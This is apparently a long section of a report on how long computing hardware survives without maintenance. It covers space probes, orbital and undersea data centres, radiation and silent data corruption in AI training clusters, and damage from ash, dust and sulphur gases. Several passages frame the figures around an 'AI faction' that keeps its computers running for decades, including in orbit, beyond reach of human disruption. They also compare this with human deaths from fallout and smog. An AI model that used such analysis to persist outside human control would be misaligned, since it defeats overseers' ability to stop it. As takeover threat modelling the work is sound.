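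InSight's panels produced about 5,000 watt-hours a day after it landed in 2018 and about 500 by May 2022. Gusts of wind had occasionally cleaned Opportunity's panels, but they did less to clean InSight's. Engineers used InSight's robotic arm to trickle sand beside the panels so the wind would blow the grains across them and carry off some of the dust. This helped only a little.

On the Moon, night lasts about 14 Earth days and the temperature falls below −170 °C, which can ruin batteries and crack solder. India's Vikram lander touched down in August 2023 and never restarted after its first night. The American lander Odysseus also failed to restart after its first night in 2024. Japan's SLIM lander survived three nights that year, although its engineers had not designed it to survive any. China's Chang'e 4 lander, which carries plutonium heaters, worked for years.

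Opportunity, InSight and probably Vikram all failed because they ran out of energy or heat, before their computers wore out.

### What made the long lives possible

Engineers treat the planned life of a spacecraft as a minimum, so long survival is less surprising than it looks. Suppose they design a rover to have a 99 per cent chance of lasting 90 Martian days, and its risk of failure is the same every day. Half of such rovers would still be working after about 6,200 Martian days (90 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.99). Opportunity lasted about 5,100. Real parts wear out, so the risk would not stay constant, but the example shows how much a wide safety margin can extend a machine's life.

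Spare parts also help. Curiosity has two identical computers. Engineers switched to the second in 2013, when the first developed a memory fault, and switched back in 2018, when the second had problems. A pump with a 10 per cent chance of failing each year has a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years. With two pumps, either of which can do the job alone, the chance that at least one lasts is 58 per cent, and with three it is 72 per cent.

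The old probes also do little work by modern standards, and running on low power limits heat and wear. Voyager 1's computers have about 70 kilobytes of memory in total, and Curiosity runs on about 110 watts.

All of these machines relied on engineers on Earth to diagnose faults and find ways around them. In December 2016, the mechanism that pushes Curiosity's drill forward became unreliable. Engineers spent more than a year testing another method on a copy of the rover, then had Curiosity drill by pushing with its whole arm. An AI system might do this kind of work, but only if the fault had not disabled the computers it ran on.

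Finally, people remember the successes, and judging the durability of machines by Voyager and Opportunity alone gives far too high an estimate. About half of all missions to Mars have failed. The British lander Beagle 2 reached the surface a month before Opportunity and never made contact. Pictures from orbit later showed that its solar panels had not fully opened.

### A data centre that nobody repairs

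If a fraction f of the machines fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is (1 − f)^t. The table compares several rates. Two come from Microsoft's Project Natick, the undersea data centre described earlier, and its comparison group on land.

| Failing each year | Working after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (Natick, under water) | 98% | 97% | 93% |
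| 2.9% (Natick, on land) | 86% | 75% | 56% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 9% (Meta's AI chips, high estimate) | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

The figure of 9 per cent comes from Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 models. The company ran 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for 54 days and counted 419 unexpected interruptions. It attributed 148 to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' memory. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, 1.3 per cent would have failed in 54 days, or about 9 per cent in a year. Many faulty chips work again after a restart, so the rate of permanent loss was probably lower.

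The Natick figures are probably too optimistic for AI hardware. The experiment used ordinary servers, which produced far less heat than AI servers, and lasted only 25 months. All the figures assume a constant failure rate, although failures usually become more common as parts age.

For AI, a slow loss of chips may not matter much. One server can run many AI models, so an AI faction that needed only a tenth of its computers could lose 10 per cent of the remaining ones each year for about 22 years. But the chips share pumps, transformers and switches, and the failure of one of these can stop thousands of chips at once. Voyager has backups for its most important parts. A data centre also has backups, but its operators expect a technician to replace a failed pump within hours or days, before the next one fails.

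### Computers in orbit

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, who set out Google's plan for data centres in orbit, say that replacing failed AI chips by hand, as technicians do now, would be impracticable in space. Their simplest solution is to launch spares. If 9 per cent of the chips failed each year, Google would have to launch 160 for every 100 it wanted working at the end of a five-year mission.

Google launched its first test satellite on 1 October 2026, carrying four of its TPU chips. The chips should run for about a year, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*. The satellite has already used one of Google's AI models to generate a short poem. It has only 1 kilowatt of power, so it can run one chip at a time for about 20 minutes, according to Business Today's *Google’s AI satellite sends first poem from space using onboard chip*. Travis Beals, who leads the project,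 said the chips can run for about 15 minutes before they have to cool off. Google plans two more satellites in 2027.

The start-up Starcloud put an Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025 and trained a small AI model on it. SpaceX has the largest plan. It applied on 30 January 2026 to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, according to a notice from the American communications regulator, the FCC (2026). SpaceX said in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that the satellites would use "abundant solar energy and radiative cooling". Blue Origin has applied for 51,600 satellites, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026).

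The FCC approved SpaceX's plan for a million data center satellites on 25 November 2026. Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon's satellite business, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the FCC to refuse. The objections included the risk of collisions and of satellites failing before their operators can dispose of them. Failures make collisions more likely because a dead satellite cannot steer out of the way. If 5 per cent of a million satellites failed each year, 50,000 would go out of control in the first year. SpaceX promised to test each satellite at a low altitude before raising it.

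### Radiation in orbit

The radiation dose depends heavily on the orbit and the shielding. Google and SpaceX both want to use sun-synchronous orbits. Some of these follow the line between day and night, which keeps solar panels in almost constant sunlight. The table shows how long a chip would take to absorb 20 Gy, the dose at which the memory of Google's TPU began to malfunction, in different orbits.

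| Orbit | Shielding | Dose (Gy per year) | Time to reach 20 Gy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-synchronous, about 650 km | 10 mm of aluminium | 1.5 | 13 years | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues |
| Sun-synchronous | 4 mm of aluminium | Under 10 | Over 2 years | Dijks and colleagues |
| 1,600 km | About 20 mm of water and aluminium | 10 | 2 years | *Tether-Based Architecture* |
| Geostationary, 35,786 km | A few mm of aluminium | 40–60 | 4–6 months | Turyshev |
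| Medium Earth orbit | 4 mm of aluminium | Over 300 | Under a month | Dijks and colleagues |

The figures come from models of radiation around the Earth. *Comparative Investigation of Radiation-Driven Failure Mechanisms in Photonic–Electronic Optical Communication Terminals* (Dijks, De Jong and colleagues, 2026) covers equipment that sends data by laser. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) gives five-year doses as rough guides for designers. At the lowest dose in the table, Google's memory chips should comfortably outlast a five-year mission. A person behind the same shielding would exceed NASA's career limit for astronauts, 0.6 Sv, within five months.

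Radiation also makes computers crash without damaging them. In Google's tests, the server that controls the TPUs crashed about once for every 4 to 4.5 Gy absorbed by its processor, and about as often because of its memory. At 1.5 Gy a year, the two together would cause a crash about every 17 months. A restart would usually fix it, but an unattended satellite needs a separate circuit to reboot the computer when it stops responding.

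### Cooling without air

In a vacuum, a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. The heat given off by each square metre of radiator is:

Heat per square metre = ε × σ × T⁴

Here ε is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates (about 0.9 for a good radiator), σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 330 K, or 57 °C, each square metre radiates about 600 watts. A one-megawatt data centre would need about 1,650 square metres of radiating surface, roughly a quarter of a football pitch.

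Hotter radiators can be much smaller, because the heat a radiator gives off rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates that a radiator at 350 K (77 °C) would need an area of about 1,500 square metres, allowing for parts of the spacecraft that block some of its view of space. But the chips have to be hotter than the radiator, or the heat won't flow out of them.

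These areas don't account for the heat that the radiators absorb from the Sun and the Earth. If they absorb 20 per cent as much as they emit, the area has to grow by 25 per cent, and at 40 per cent it has to grow by 67 per cent. Turyshev's main example of a one-megawatt satellite needs 2,500 square metres. Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, cites 13,000 square feet, about 1,200 square metres.

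SpaceX's satellites would each have solar panels that generate up to 250 kilowatts and 110 square metres of radiators that give off heat from both sides, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. At about 57 °C, the radiators would shed about 133 kilowatts. To shed all 250, they would have to run at about 113 °C, which is hotter than most processors can tolerate. SpaceX would therefore have to run the satellites well below peak power or use heat pumps, which can make the radiators hotter than the chips.

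A large radiator is also more likely to be hit by small meteoroids and debris, which can puncture it and let the coolant escape. Turyshev gives the chance of no punctures as e^(−φAT), where φ is the number of punctures per square metre per year, A the area and T the time in years. If each 1,000 square metres suffered one puncture a year, a rate invented for illustration, a radiator of 2,500 square metres would have an average of 12.5 punctures in five years, and the chance of none would be about 4 in a million. Designers therefore have to divide the radiator into sections with valves, so that a leak disables only one section, but the extra valves and pipes add weight.

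Weight matters because of launch costs. Turyshev estimates that building and launching a satellite would have to cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to compete with data centres on Earth. A Falcon 9 launch alone costs 3.4 to 13.5 times as much.

### Replacing satellites instead of repairing them

Turyshev also assumes that nobody will go into orbit to repair satellites, so operators will have to replace the ones that fail. His examples use yearly losses of 10 and 20 per cent, which would leave 61 and 37 per cent of the satellites after five years. He chose these rates to illustrate the cost. Nobody has yet run enough data-centre satellites to measure the real rates.

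An AI faction's computers in orbit would be safe from fallout, heatwaves and power cuts on the ground, and could keep running for years as long as they had sunlight. But satellites in low orbits eventually fall. Google's test satellite will burn up in the atmosphere within about six years unless something else destroys it first. If SpaceX launched all one million satellites and each lasted five years, as its Starlink satellites are meant to, it would have to build and launch about 550 a day to maintain that number.

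## How often do computers make errors that nobody notices?

A single chip rarely makes errors that nobody notices, but a large cluster makes them regularly. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, detected 18 in 35 million chip-hours of AI training. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one about every 20 hours. Faulty chips, not cosmic rays, caused all 18. Such errors have so far delayed AI companies' work without shutting their clusters down.

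### How a particle flips a bit

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space. When they hit the air, they produce showers of neutrons, and some of these reach the ground. A neutron has no electric charge and usually passes through a chip without effect, but occasionally one hits the nucleus of a silicon atom and sends it, or pieces of it, through the chip. These charged pieces free electrons along their path. A memory cell stores a bit as a tiny amount of charge, and if the cell collects more than a threshold called the critical charge, the bit flips. Engineers call this a soft error because the cell is undamaged and will store the next value correctly.

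Guertin (2017), in *Board Level Proton Testing Book of Knowledge*, calculates that a fast proton, which has almost the same mass as a neutron, can give a silicon nucleus 26.6 million electronvolts of energy in a head-on collision. The nucleus then frees roughly 145 femtocoulombs of charge per micrometre it travels. Cells in a modern processor's built-in memory can flip at about one femtocoulomb.

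Alpha particles release about 10 femtocoulombs of charge per micrometre of silicon they cross, which is enough to cause an error. Alpha particles from outside the chip stop in its casing, but traces of uranium and thorium in the casing and solder emit them beside the silicon. In 1978 Intel engineers traced errors in memory chips to this source, and manufacturers have used purer materials since.

Smaller memory cells need less charge to flip, but particles are also less likely to hit them. The error rate per bit has generally fallen as cells have shrunk, while the number of bits on each chip has grown.

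### Counting rare failures

Engineers measure such rates in FIT, short for failures in time. One FIT is one failure per billion device-hours. A device rated at 1,000 FIT would fail about once in 114 years. In a cluster of 100,000 such devices:

100,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.1 failures an hour, or one every ten hours

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of 50,000 FIT (failures per billion device-hours) for the fast memory inside processors if it has no error correction. Across 100,000 devices, that would mean five errors an hour. Error correction cuts the rate a thousandfold, to about one error every eight days.

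### What error-correcting memory catches

A common kind of error-correcting memory adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether the number of ones in a particular group of bits is odd or even. If a bit flips, the checks for its groups fail, and the combination of failed checks shows which bit to flip back.

If two bits in the same group of 64 flip, the memory can detect the error but not locate it, so the computer normally stops the program. Three flips can look like a single error somewhere else, and the memory may then "correct" a good bit and pass on the wrong data. Designers reduce this risk by storing the bits of each group far apart, so that one particle seldom hits two of them.

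Error-correcting memory doesn't check calculations, so a particle that hits the arithmetic circuits can still cause a wrong answer. For *Thinking Inside the Box*, researchers put Google-designed AI chips in particle beams that gave them the equivalent of 104 million years of natural exposure on Earth. A single fault typically corrupted a rectangular block of results. In the proton tests by Memon and colleagues, an AI accelerator also produced wrong outputs without warning.

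### Processors that calculate wrongly

Engineers use the term silent data corruption for any wrong result that a computer doesn't report. Particle strikes can cause these errors at random, while a defective processor can make the same mistake repeatedly.

In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported that Google had found a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. A core is one of a processor's independent calculating units. One core encrypted data wrongly, then made a matching mistake during decryption that cancelled the first, so the error appeared only when a different core tried to decrypt the data.

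Dixit and colleagues tested hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines over more than 18 months and found hundreds of faulty processors, or roughly one in a thousand. That was far more than models based on soft errors had predicted. One core correctly calculated 1.1⁵² as 142, after rounding down, but gave 0 for 1.1⁵³ instead of 156. Facebook's software used the same power function to work out the size of compressed files. When the answer was zero, the software skipped the file as empty, so files went missing from a database without any fault appearing in the machine's logs.

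### The Llama 3 log

The earlier estimate that up to 9 per cent of AI chips fail each year came from a log in Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The log lists 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Silent data corruption caused only six of them, or 1.4 per cent. Software bugs caused 54, and network switches and cables caused 35.

Other researchers often give a shorter interval between failures. *TrainMover* (2024) gives 2.7 hours, and *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.78 hours. The second figure matches the interval you get by counting all 466 interruptions in the log, including 47 for planned maintenance.

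The cluster's graphics processors (GPUs) worked in step, so one failure could stop all of them. After a failure, software restarted the job from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. Meta still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training, and its staff had to make significant interventions only three times.

The six cases are only the ones Meta noticed. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored ByteDance's training jobs and found 18 errors, only three of which caused a visible failure. If Meta noticed the same share of its errors, it had about 36 in total, though the numbers are too small for a reliable estimate.

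| Where | What engineers found | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google's servers, 2021 | A few faulty cores per several thousand machines | 1 per 1,000 machines |
| Facebook's servers, 2021 | Hundreds of faulty processors in hundreds of thousands of machines | 1 per 1,000 machines |
| Meta's Llama 3 cluster, 2024 | 6 interruptions in 21 million GPU-hours | 280 FIT |
| ByteDance's AI clusters, 2026 | 18 errors in 35 million GPU-hours | 510 FIT |

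Google also estimated that silent errors occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Meta's six silent errors in 54 days average one every nine days.

### Finding the faulty chip

Lei and colleagues' system at ByteDance checks calculations during training. Most of the work in training is multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. If C = A × B, the row sums of C must equal A multiplied by the row sums of B. For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with row sums 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these also gives 41 and 93. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the check takes about one ten-thousandth as many multiplications as the original calculation.

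Rounding also causes small mismatches. When a difference looks suspicious, the system repeats part of the calculation while the GPU is idle and compares the results bit by bit. It also compares the results of calculations that training already does twice. These checks together slowed training by 0.86 per cent.

The 18 errors came from 13 GPUs, and the error rate fell as engineers removed those GPUs. Each error recurred on the GPU where it first appeared, so Lei and colleagues ruled out cosmic rays. In one case, a bit flipped in a GPU's memory and its error correction failed to catch it.

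Ordinary hardware tests miss many of these chips. In Lei and colleagues' comparison, the manufacturer's tests found only two of eight faulty machines. All eight had passed similar tests before joining the cluster, so the comparison is biased against the manufacturer's tests. But Zheng and colleagues, also at ByteDance, found that standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of defective GPUs. Some GPUs failed only with particular calculations and ranges of numbers.

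Zheng and colleagues describe ten training runs started from the same checkpoint. At least six went wrong, each at a different point, while the others ran normally. A software bug would usually have appeared at the same point each time. If a fault shows up only once in 10,000 attempts, finding the faulty GPU by repeating the work would use about as much computing as three full training runs. ByteDance's newer method replays the job on two groups of GPUs with identical data and looks for the first difference, which lets training resume within an hour.

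Many errors do little harm. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained models on machines that a cloud company had withdrawn as faulty. Most of the errors were small, but some made training temporarily worse or led to a different final model. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that repeating the latest training step was usually enough to undo the damage. They tested only models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

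### Altitude, rock and orbit

About 1,030 grams of air lie above each square centimetre of ground at sea level. The number of neutrons falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 131 grams of air per square centimetre they pass through, so there are many more of them at high altitude. The cosmic-ray showers that produce these neutrons also give people a small radiation dose.

| Place | Air overhead (g/cm²) | Neutrons compared with sea level | Yearly dose to a person from cosmic rays (mSv) |
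|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 1,030 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Denver, 1,600 m | 850 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Leadville, Colorado, 3,100 m | 710 | 12 | 1 |
| Airliner at 10,000 m | 270 | About 300 | About 40, if someone stayed all year |

The total error rate rises less steeply with altitude than the number of neutrons does, because altitude doesn't change the number of alpha particles from the casing. Suppose neutrons and alpha particles each cause half of a device's 1,000 FIT at sea level. In Leadville, where there are 12 times as many neutrons, its rate would be 500 × 12 + 500, or 6,500 FIT. Three metres of rock would stop more than 99 per cent of the neutrons but none of the alpha particles, so putting the device in an underground data centre would only halve its sea-level rate.

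Fallout would add few soft errors. Its gamma rays and electrons deposit too little charge in one place to flip most memory cells, and its alpha particles can't get through a chip's casing. Fallout would harm chips mainly through the accumulated radiation dose.

Error rates are much higher in orbit. Guertin's worst-case estimate for an untested circuit board on the International Space Station is 0.1 radiation events a day, or about 4 million FIT. Shielding helps little, since increasing it from one inch of aluminium to seven cuts the number of particles only about tenfold. During a solar flare the particle count can rise more than a thousandfold, so operators often switch satellites to a safer mode.

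### Heat and ageing

Only a quarter of the faults that Zheng and colleagues studied appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, and 40 per cent appeared after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. The GPUs' temperature sensors and error-correction counts gave no warning.

Heat would probably make GPUs develop these faults faster. ByteDance found 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would develop about 330 faulty ones a year. If running at 80 °C instead of 60 °C quadrupled the rate, as in the earlier Arrhenius example, there would be about 1,300 a year, or 1.3 per cent of the cluster. By comparison, 9 per cent a year might fail outright on the high estimate from Meta's log.

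Llama 3 training also ran 1 to 2 per cent slower in the hottest part of the day, because the GPUs adjusted their speed.

### Lost time and lost lives

Errors can stop a cluster if they force restarts often enough. If a cluster loses 15 minutes to each restart and fails every three hours, it loses about 8 per cent of its time. With a failure every 30 minutes it loses half, and with one every 15 minutes it makes no progress.

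A training cluster of 100,000 of the devices in the Leadville example would have an error every hour and a half. Even if every error forced a restart, the cluster would lose only about a sixth of its time. In orbit, 10,000 boards at Guertin's worst-case rate would have an event every minute and a half, so they could not train a model synchronously without much better protection. Each board could still run finished models on its own, restarting about every ten days.

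A wrong result that controls a pump or a robot could do damage before anyone noticed it. Aircraft and spacecraft designers often have three computers do the same calculation and accept the majority answer. If each computer makes an independent error once in a million calculations, two or more will be wrong on the same calculation about three times in a trillion. This method triples the computing needed, and it doesn't help if all three computers share a design fault.

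Low doses of radiation also cause errors in people that nobody notices. Cells repair most of the damage to their DNA within hours, but they make some repairs wrongly, and dividing cells copy the mistakes, which may lead to cancer decades later. Scientists usually estimate that each sievert raises a person's risk of dying of cancer by about 5 percentage points, although they dispute whether this holds for very small doses. If 10,000 people each received 0.34 Sv, the dose calculated earlier for two weeks in a cellar, about 170 of them would die of cancer as a result. About 2,000 would have died of cancer anyway, and doctors usually could not tell which deaths the radiation had caused.

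## What do dust, volcanic ash, soot and corrosive gases do to electronics?

Dry dust rarely breaks a computer, but damp ash and sulphur gases can. New Zealand researchers ran ten laptops in falling ash for four to seven days, and all ten survived. But 3 millimetres of wet ash can short-circuit a high-voltage power line. Hydrogen sulphide corrodes circuits at concentrations that people can breathe for years without a mask.

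### Blocked filters and hot parts

A hall with 1 megawatt of air-cooled servers needs about 70 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 12 °C on its way through. That is as much as 500,000 resting people breathe.

Suppose the hall draws all this air from outdoors through 75 filters, and each filter clogs after collecting 500 grams of dust. The table shows how long the filters would last.

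| Outdoor air | Particles (micrograms per cubic metre) | Time until the filters clog |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary city air | 20 | 10 months |
| Thick wildfire smoke | 500 | 12 days |
| Heavy ashfall | 10,000 | 15 hours |

The 500 grams is a round figure, and smoke would clog the filters sooner because its particles are so fine. Most data centres recirculate their air and take in little from outside. A hall that took in 1 per cent as much outside air would clog only one filter every 20 hours in the ashfall.

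Dust that gets past the filters collects between the fins of heat sinks, where it blocks airflow and traps heat. ASHRAE's *Gaseous and Particulate Contamination Guidelines for Data Centers* (2009) calls most dust harmless, but it warns about fibres from paper and cardboard and advises staff to unpack new equipment outside the data hall.

### Damp dust

Dust does more harm when it contains salt. Above a certain humidity, which depends on the salt, the dust absorbs water from the air. The wet dust corrodes metal and lets current leak between conductors that should be separate. Researchers at Bell Laboratories found in 1993 that this leakage rises exponentially with humidity, so ASHRAE recommends keeping relative humidity below 60 per cent. Wind can carry damaging sea salt 10 kilometres or more inland.

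Some particles conduct electricity even when dry. Soot does because it is mostly carbon. Zinc-coated floor tiles can grow metal whiskers up to 2 millimetres long, and a loose whisker inside a server can short a circuit running above about 25 volts.

### How sulphur gases break a circuit

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, while sewage and volcanoes give off hydrogen sulphide. These gases damage the copper and silver in electronics. Copper sulphide creeps across a circuit board until it joins two conductors and short-circuits them. Silver sulphide takes up more room than the silver it replaces, so it cracks the component's casing and lets in more gas. Eventually no silver is left, and the circuit breaks.

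Copper corrodes much faster in damp air than in dry air, but silver corrodes at the same rate in both, so drying a data hall protects only the copper. Sulphur gases are far more corrosive when nitrogen dioxide or ozone is also present.

Such failures became more common in the 2000s because components were shrinking, which left less metal to corrode and narrower gaps to bridge. The European Union also restricted lead in electronics from 2006, and many manufacturers replaced the tin-lead coating on circuit boards with thin silver or organic coatings that protect copper less well. Engineers from IBM, Intel, Dell and other companies wrote ASHRAE's 2009 guidelines in response.

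### Measuring corrosion with metal strips

The industry uses ISA 71.04, a standard from an American society of instrument engineers, to measure how corrosive a room's air is. Staff leave a copper strip in the room for a month, and a laboratory measures the corrosion on it in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). The table also gives the standard's approximate hydrogen sulphide levels in parts per billion (ppb).

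| Level | Copper corrosion (ångströms a month) | Hydrogen sulphide (ppb) | Effect on electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1, mild | Under 300 | Under 3 | Corrosion doesn't affect reliability |
| G2, moderate | 300–1,000 | 3–10 | Corrosion may affect reliability |
| G3, harsh | 1,000–2,000 | 10–50 | Corrosion is very likely |
| GX, severe | Over 2,000 | Over 50 | Only specially designed equipment should survive |

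The copper test was a poor guide to corrosion damage. IBM measured corrosion rates at 31 data centres where corrosion had already broken equipment. Copper strips corroded by an average of 71 ångströms a month and silver ones by 848, according to ASHRAE's *Gaseous and Particulate Contamination Limits for Data Centers*. The copper test alone would have rated at least 30 of the 31 sites as mild.

ASHRAE therefore set a limit of 300 ångströms a month for silver as well, though eight of the failing sites would have met that limit too. The server maker Supermicro now sets a stricter limit of 200 in its *General Data Center Environmental Specifications*. IBM surveyed only sites with failures, so its figures don't show how many data centres with the same corrosion had no failures.

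Corrosion failures seem to be common near the sea. ASHRAE cites measurements at 59 coastal sites, 50 of which reported such failures. The other nine all had extra air cleaning. The figures come from an employee of AAF International, which sells air filters, and the sites may not be typical.

### Computers in volcanic ash

Volcanic ash is made of tiny fragments of rock and glass coated with salts and acids from the eruption. Gordon, Cole and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Volcanic Ash on Computers and Electronic Equipment*, poured ash onto three desktop computers in a sealed box. The computers failed after 100 to 150 hours, mostly when the researchers sprayed water mist into the airflow. Some worked again after drying out. A cooling fan's bearings still worked after 720 hours, apparently because the brittle ash broke into a fine powder that caused little wear.

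The ash in those tests lacked the salt coating that makes fresh ash conductive. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (2012), in *Vulnerability of laptop computers to volcanic ash and gas*, soaked crushed basalt in water from a volcano's crater lake to imitate fresh ash. They dropped it on ten working laptops for 100 to 160 hours, at about 500 grams per square metre an hour, which built up layers as deep as 100 millimetres.

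No laptop failed permanently, though three overheated and shut down temporarily. Blocked vents made some run 5 to 10 °C hotter. Prolonged heating could shorten their lives, since the Arrhenius formula gives about twice the failure rate at 70 °C as at 60 °C. Hard drives survived until the researchers removed their seals and filters, and then failed within about two minutes. In very humid air, the ash stuck to the outside of the laptops and did not get in.

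Wilson and colleagues left three laptops within 2 metres of volcanic gas vents for five hours. The one beside the most active vent still worked normally 18 months later. Nine bare circuit boards left near the vents for 26 hours all corroded. The worst damage stopped a computer from starting when the board was plugged in.

Laptops take in relatively little ash because their fans are small and run only when needed. Desktops have larger fans and openings, and air-cooled AI servers move far more air than desktops. The tests also lasted only days, while *Advice for Electronics and Computers* (2017) warns that ash may corrode equipment over months to years.

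### Power lines and substations

Volcanic ash can stop a data centre without getting inside it, by cutting off its power. Glass or porcelain insulators hold high-voltage lines away from their steel towers. Wet ash on an insulator conducts electricity, and if enough current leaks through it, an arc jumps across the surface. This arc, called a flashover, trips the circuit breakers and sometimes shatters the insulator.

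*Potential impacts from tephra fall to electric power systems* (Wardman, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) reviews the effects of nine eruptions since 1980. Dry ash did not cause flashover, an electrical arc across the surface of an insulator, but wet ash did at depths of as little as 3 millimetres. Rain can therefore cut the power days after an eruption. Ash from Mount St Helens fell dry in May 1980, and power lines in the north-western United States failed over the following week as 7 to 12 millimetres of rain fell. One operator counted about 50 outages, the longest lasting nearly eight hours.

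After the Chaitén eruption in Chile in 2008, 10 to 20 per cent of the insulators on a 68-kilometre stretch of power line flashed over, and the company replaced them all. Just over the border in Argentina, the Futaleufú hydroelectric dam had to stop generating when its power lines failed, although the ash did not damage its turbines.

The risk of flashover from wet ash is uncertain because operators seldom report insulators that survive. Wardman and colleagues found two cases without flashover, one with ash 300 millimetres deep. Above about 100 millimetres, the weight of the ash can also bring down lines and weak poles, according to GNS Science's *Advice for Power Transmission and Distribution System Operators*.

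Ash in rivers can wear out hydroelectric turbines. After New Zealand's Ruapehu volcano erupted in 1995, the turbines at one power station wore as much in seven months as they normally would in about 15 years.

### Smoke damage

Smoke from a burning building can harm machines that the flames never reach. It leaves conductive soot, and burning PVC cable insulation gives off hydrogen chloride, which turns into hydrochloric acid in damp air. The acid keeps corroding metal after the fire is out.

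On 26 September 2025, a lithium battery caught fire while workers were replacing it at South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon. The fire destroyed 96 computer systems in one room. Two other rooms on the same floor held another 234 systems (The Asia Business Daily, *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%... 167 Systems Recovered*, 2025). The government planned to restart that floor only after specialists had removed the dust, which it expected to take one to two weeks (The Asia Business Daily, *96 Systems Completely Destroyed, Four Weeks Expected for Relocation and Setup*).

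By the thirteenth day after the fire, crews had cleaned one of the two rooms, but it still had no power. In all, 709 systems had stopped, many of them on other floors, and half had been restored after 21 days (The Asia Business Daily, *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*). Soot was only one cause of the delay. Many systems also depended on others that were still down.

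Smoke in a burning room can contain thousands of times as much soot as thick wildfire smoke outdoors, so a distant wildfire threatens a data centre mainly by clogging its filters.

### What the same air does to people

People tolerate low levels of hydrogen sulphide much better than electronics do. In Rotorua, a New Zealand city on a geothermal field, many of the tens of thousands of residents breathe about 20 ppb. Studies have found no clear harm to their lungs or thinking, yet the ISA 71.04 standard would class that air as harsh for electronics. The American workplace ceiling is generally 20,000 ppb, which is 400 times the level at which the standard's severe class begins. But at around 1,000,000 ppb, the gas can make a person collapse after a breath or two.

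Sulphur dioxide harms people and machines at more similar levels. About 200 ppb can bring on an asthma attack within minutes. After an eruption on the Japanese island of Miyake in 2000, the gas averaged 275 ppb at a test site, and corrosion completely covered copper and silver plates there within a month. Authorities evacuated the island for more than four years, and residents who returned had to carry gas masks.

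Fine particles kill mainly people who are old or already ill. Daily deaths rise by roughly 0.7 per cent for each extra 10 micrograms of these particles per cubic metre of air. In London's smog of December 1952, smoke reached several thousand micrograms per cubic metre. The smog killed about 4,000 people in the first weeks, or one in 2,000 Londoners, and some later estimates are three times as high.

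Ash irritates the eyes and throat but rarely kills people who breathe it for a few days. Its weight is more dangerous. When Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, roofs collapsed under wet ash and killed around 300 people.

A well-fitted N95 mask costs about a dollar and lets in at most about a tenth of the particles. Gases pass through it, so people need a mask with chemical cartridges for sulphur dioxide or hydrogen sulphide. Ordinary cartridges don't remove the carbon monoxide in smoke.

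### What defences cost

Filters make fans work harder. If the filters in the 1-megawatt hall add 100 pascals of resistance when clean and 250 when dirty, and the fans are 60 per cent efficient, the extra power is:

70 × 100 / 0.6 ≈ 12 kilowatts, rising to 70 × 250 / 0.6 ≈ 29 kilowatts

That is 1 to 3 per cent of what the servers use. At $50 each, a new set of 75 filters would cost about $3,750, a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of dollars that 1 megawatt of AI servers costs. In heavy ashfall, delivering and fitting a new set every 15 hours would be harder than paying for it. Carbon filters can remove sulphur gases, but they also need replacing.

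Sealing a room against dust also traps heat. When Japan's Shinmoe-dake volcano erupted in 2011, a power company blocked the windows of its transformer sheds. Months later, in summer, the sheds overheated, and the company had to fit filters instead.

Liquid-cooled servers need much less air, though many still use fans for power supplies and other parts. The outdoor coolers also need air, and ash can block their fins. Microsoft's sealed undersea tube avoided all of these problems.

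Backup generators also need clean air. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, workers clean or change the air filters on the power station's diesel generators every day during ashfall. If wet ash cut the power lines to a data centre, its generators would have to start in the same ash.

Manufacturers can seal a robot's joints and electronics against dust, but the seals wear and trap heat. Boston Dynamics rates its Spot robot as protected against dust, but not dust-tight. Little public evidence shows how long such a robot would last in volcanic ash.

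### Machines compared with a person in a mask

| Exposure | Unprotected machines | Person without a mask | Person in a suitable mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen sulphide at 50 ppb for a year | Circuits corrode | Notices a bad smell | Unharmed |
| Dry ashfall for a few days | Most keep working | Sore eyes and a cough | Little harm |
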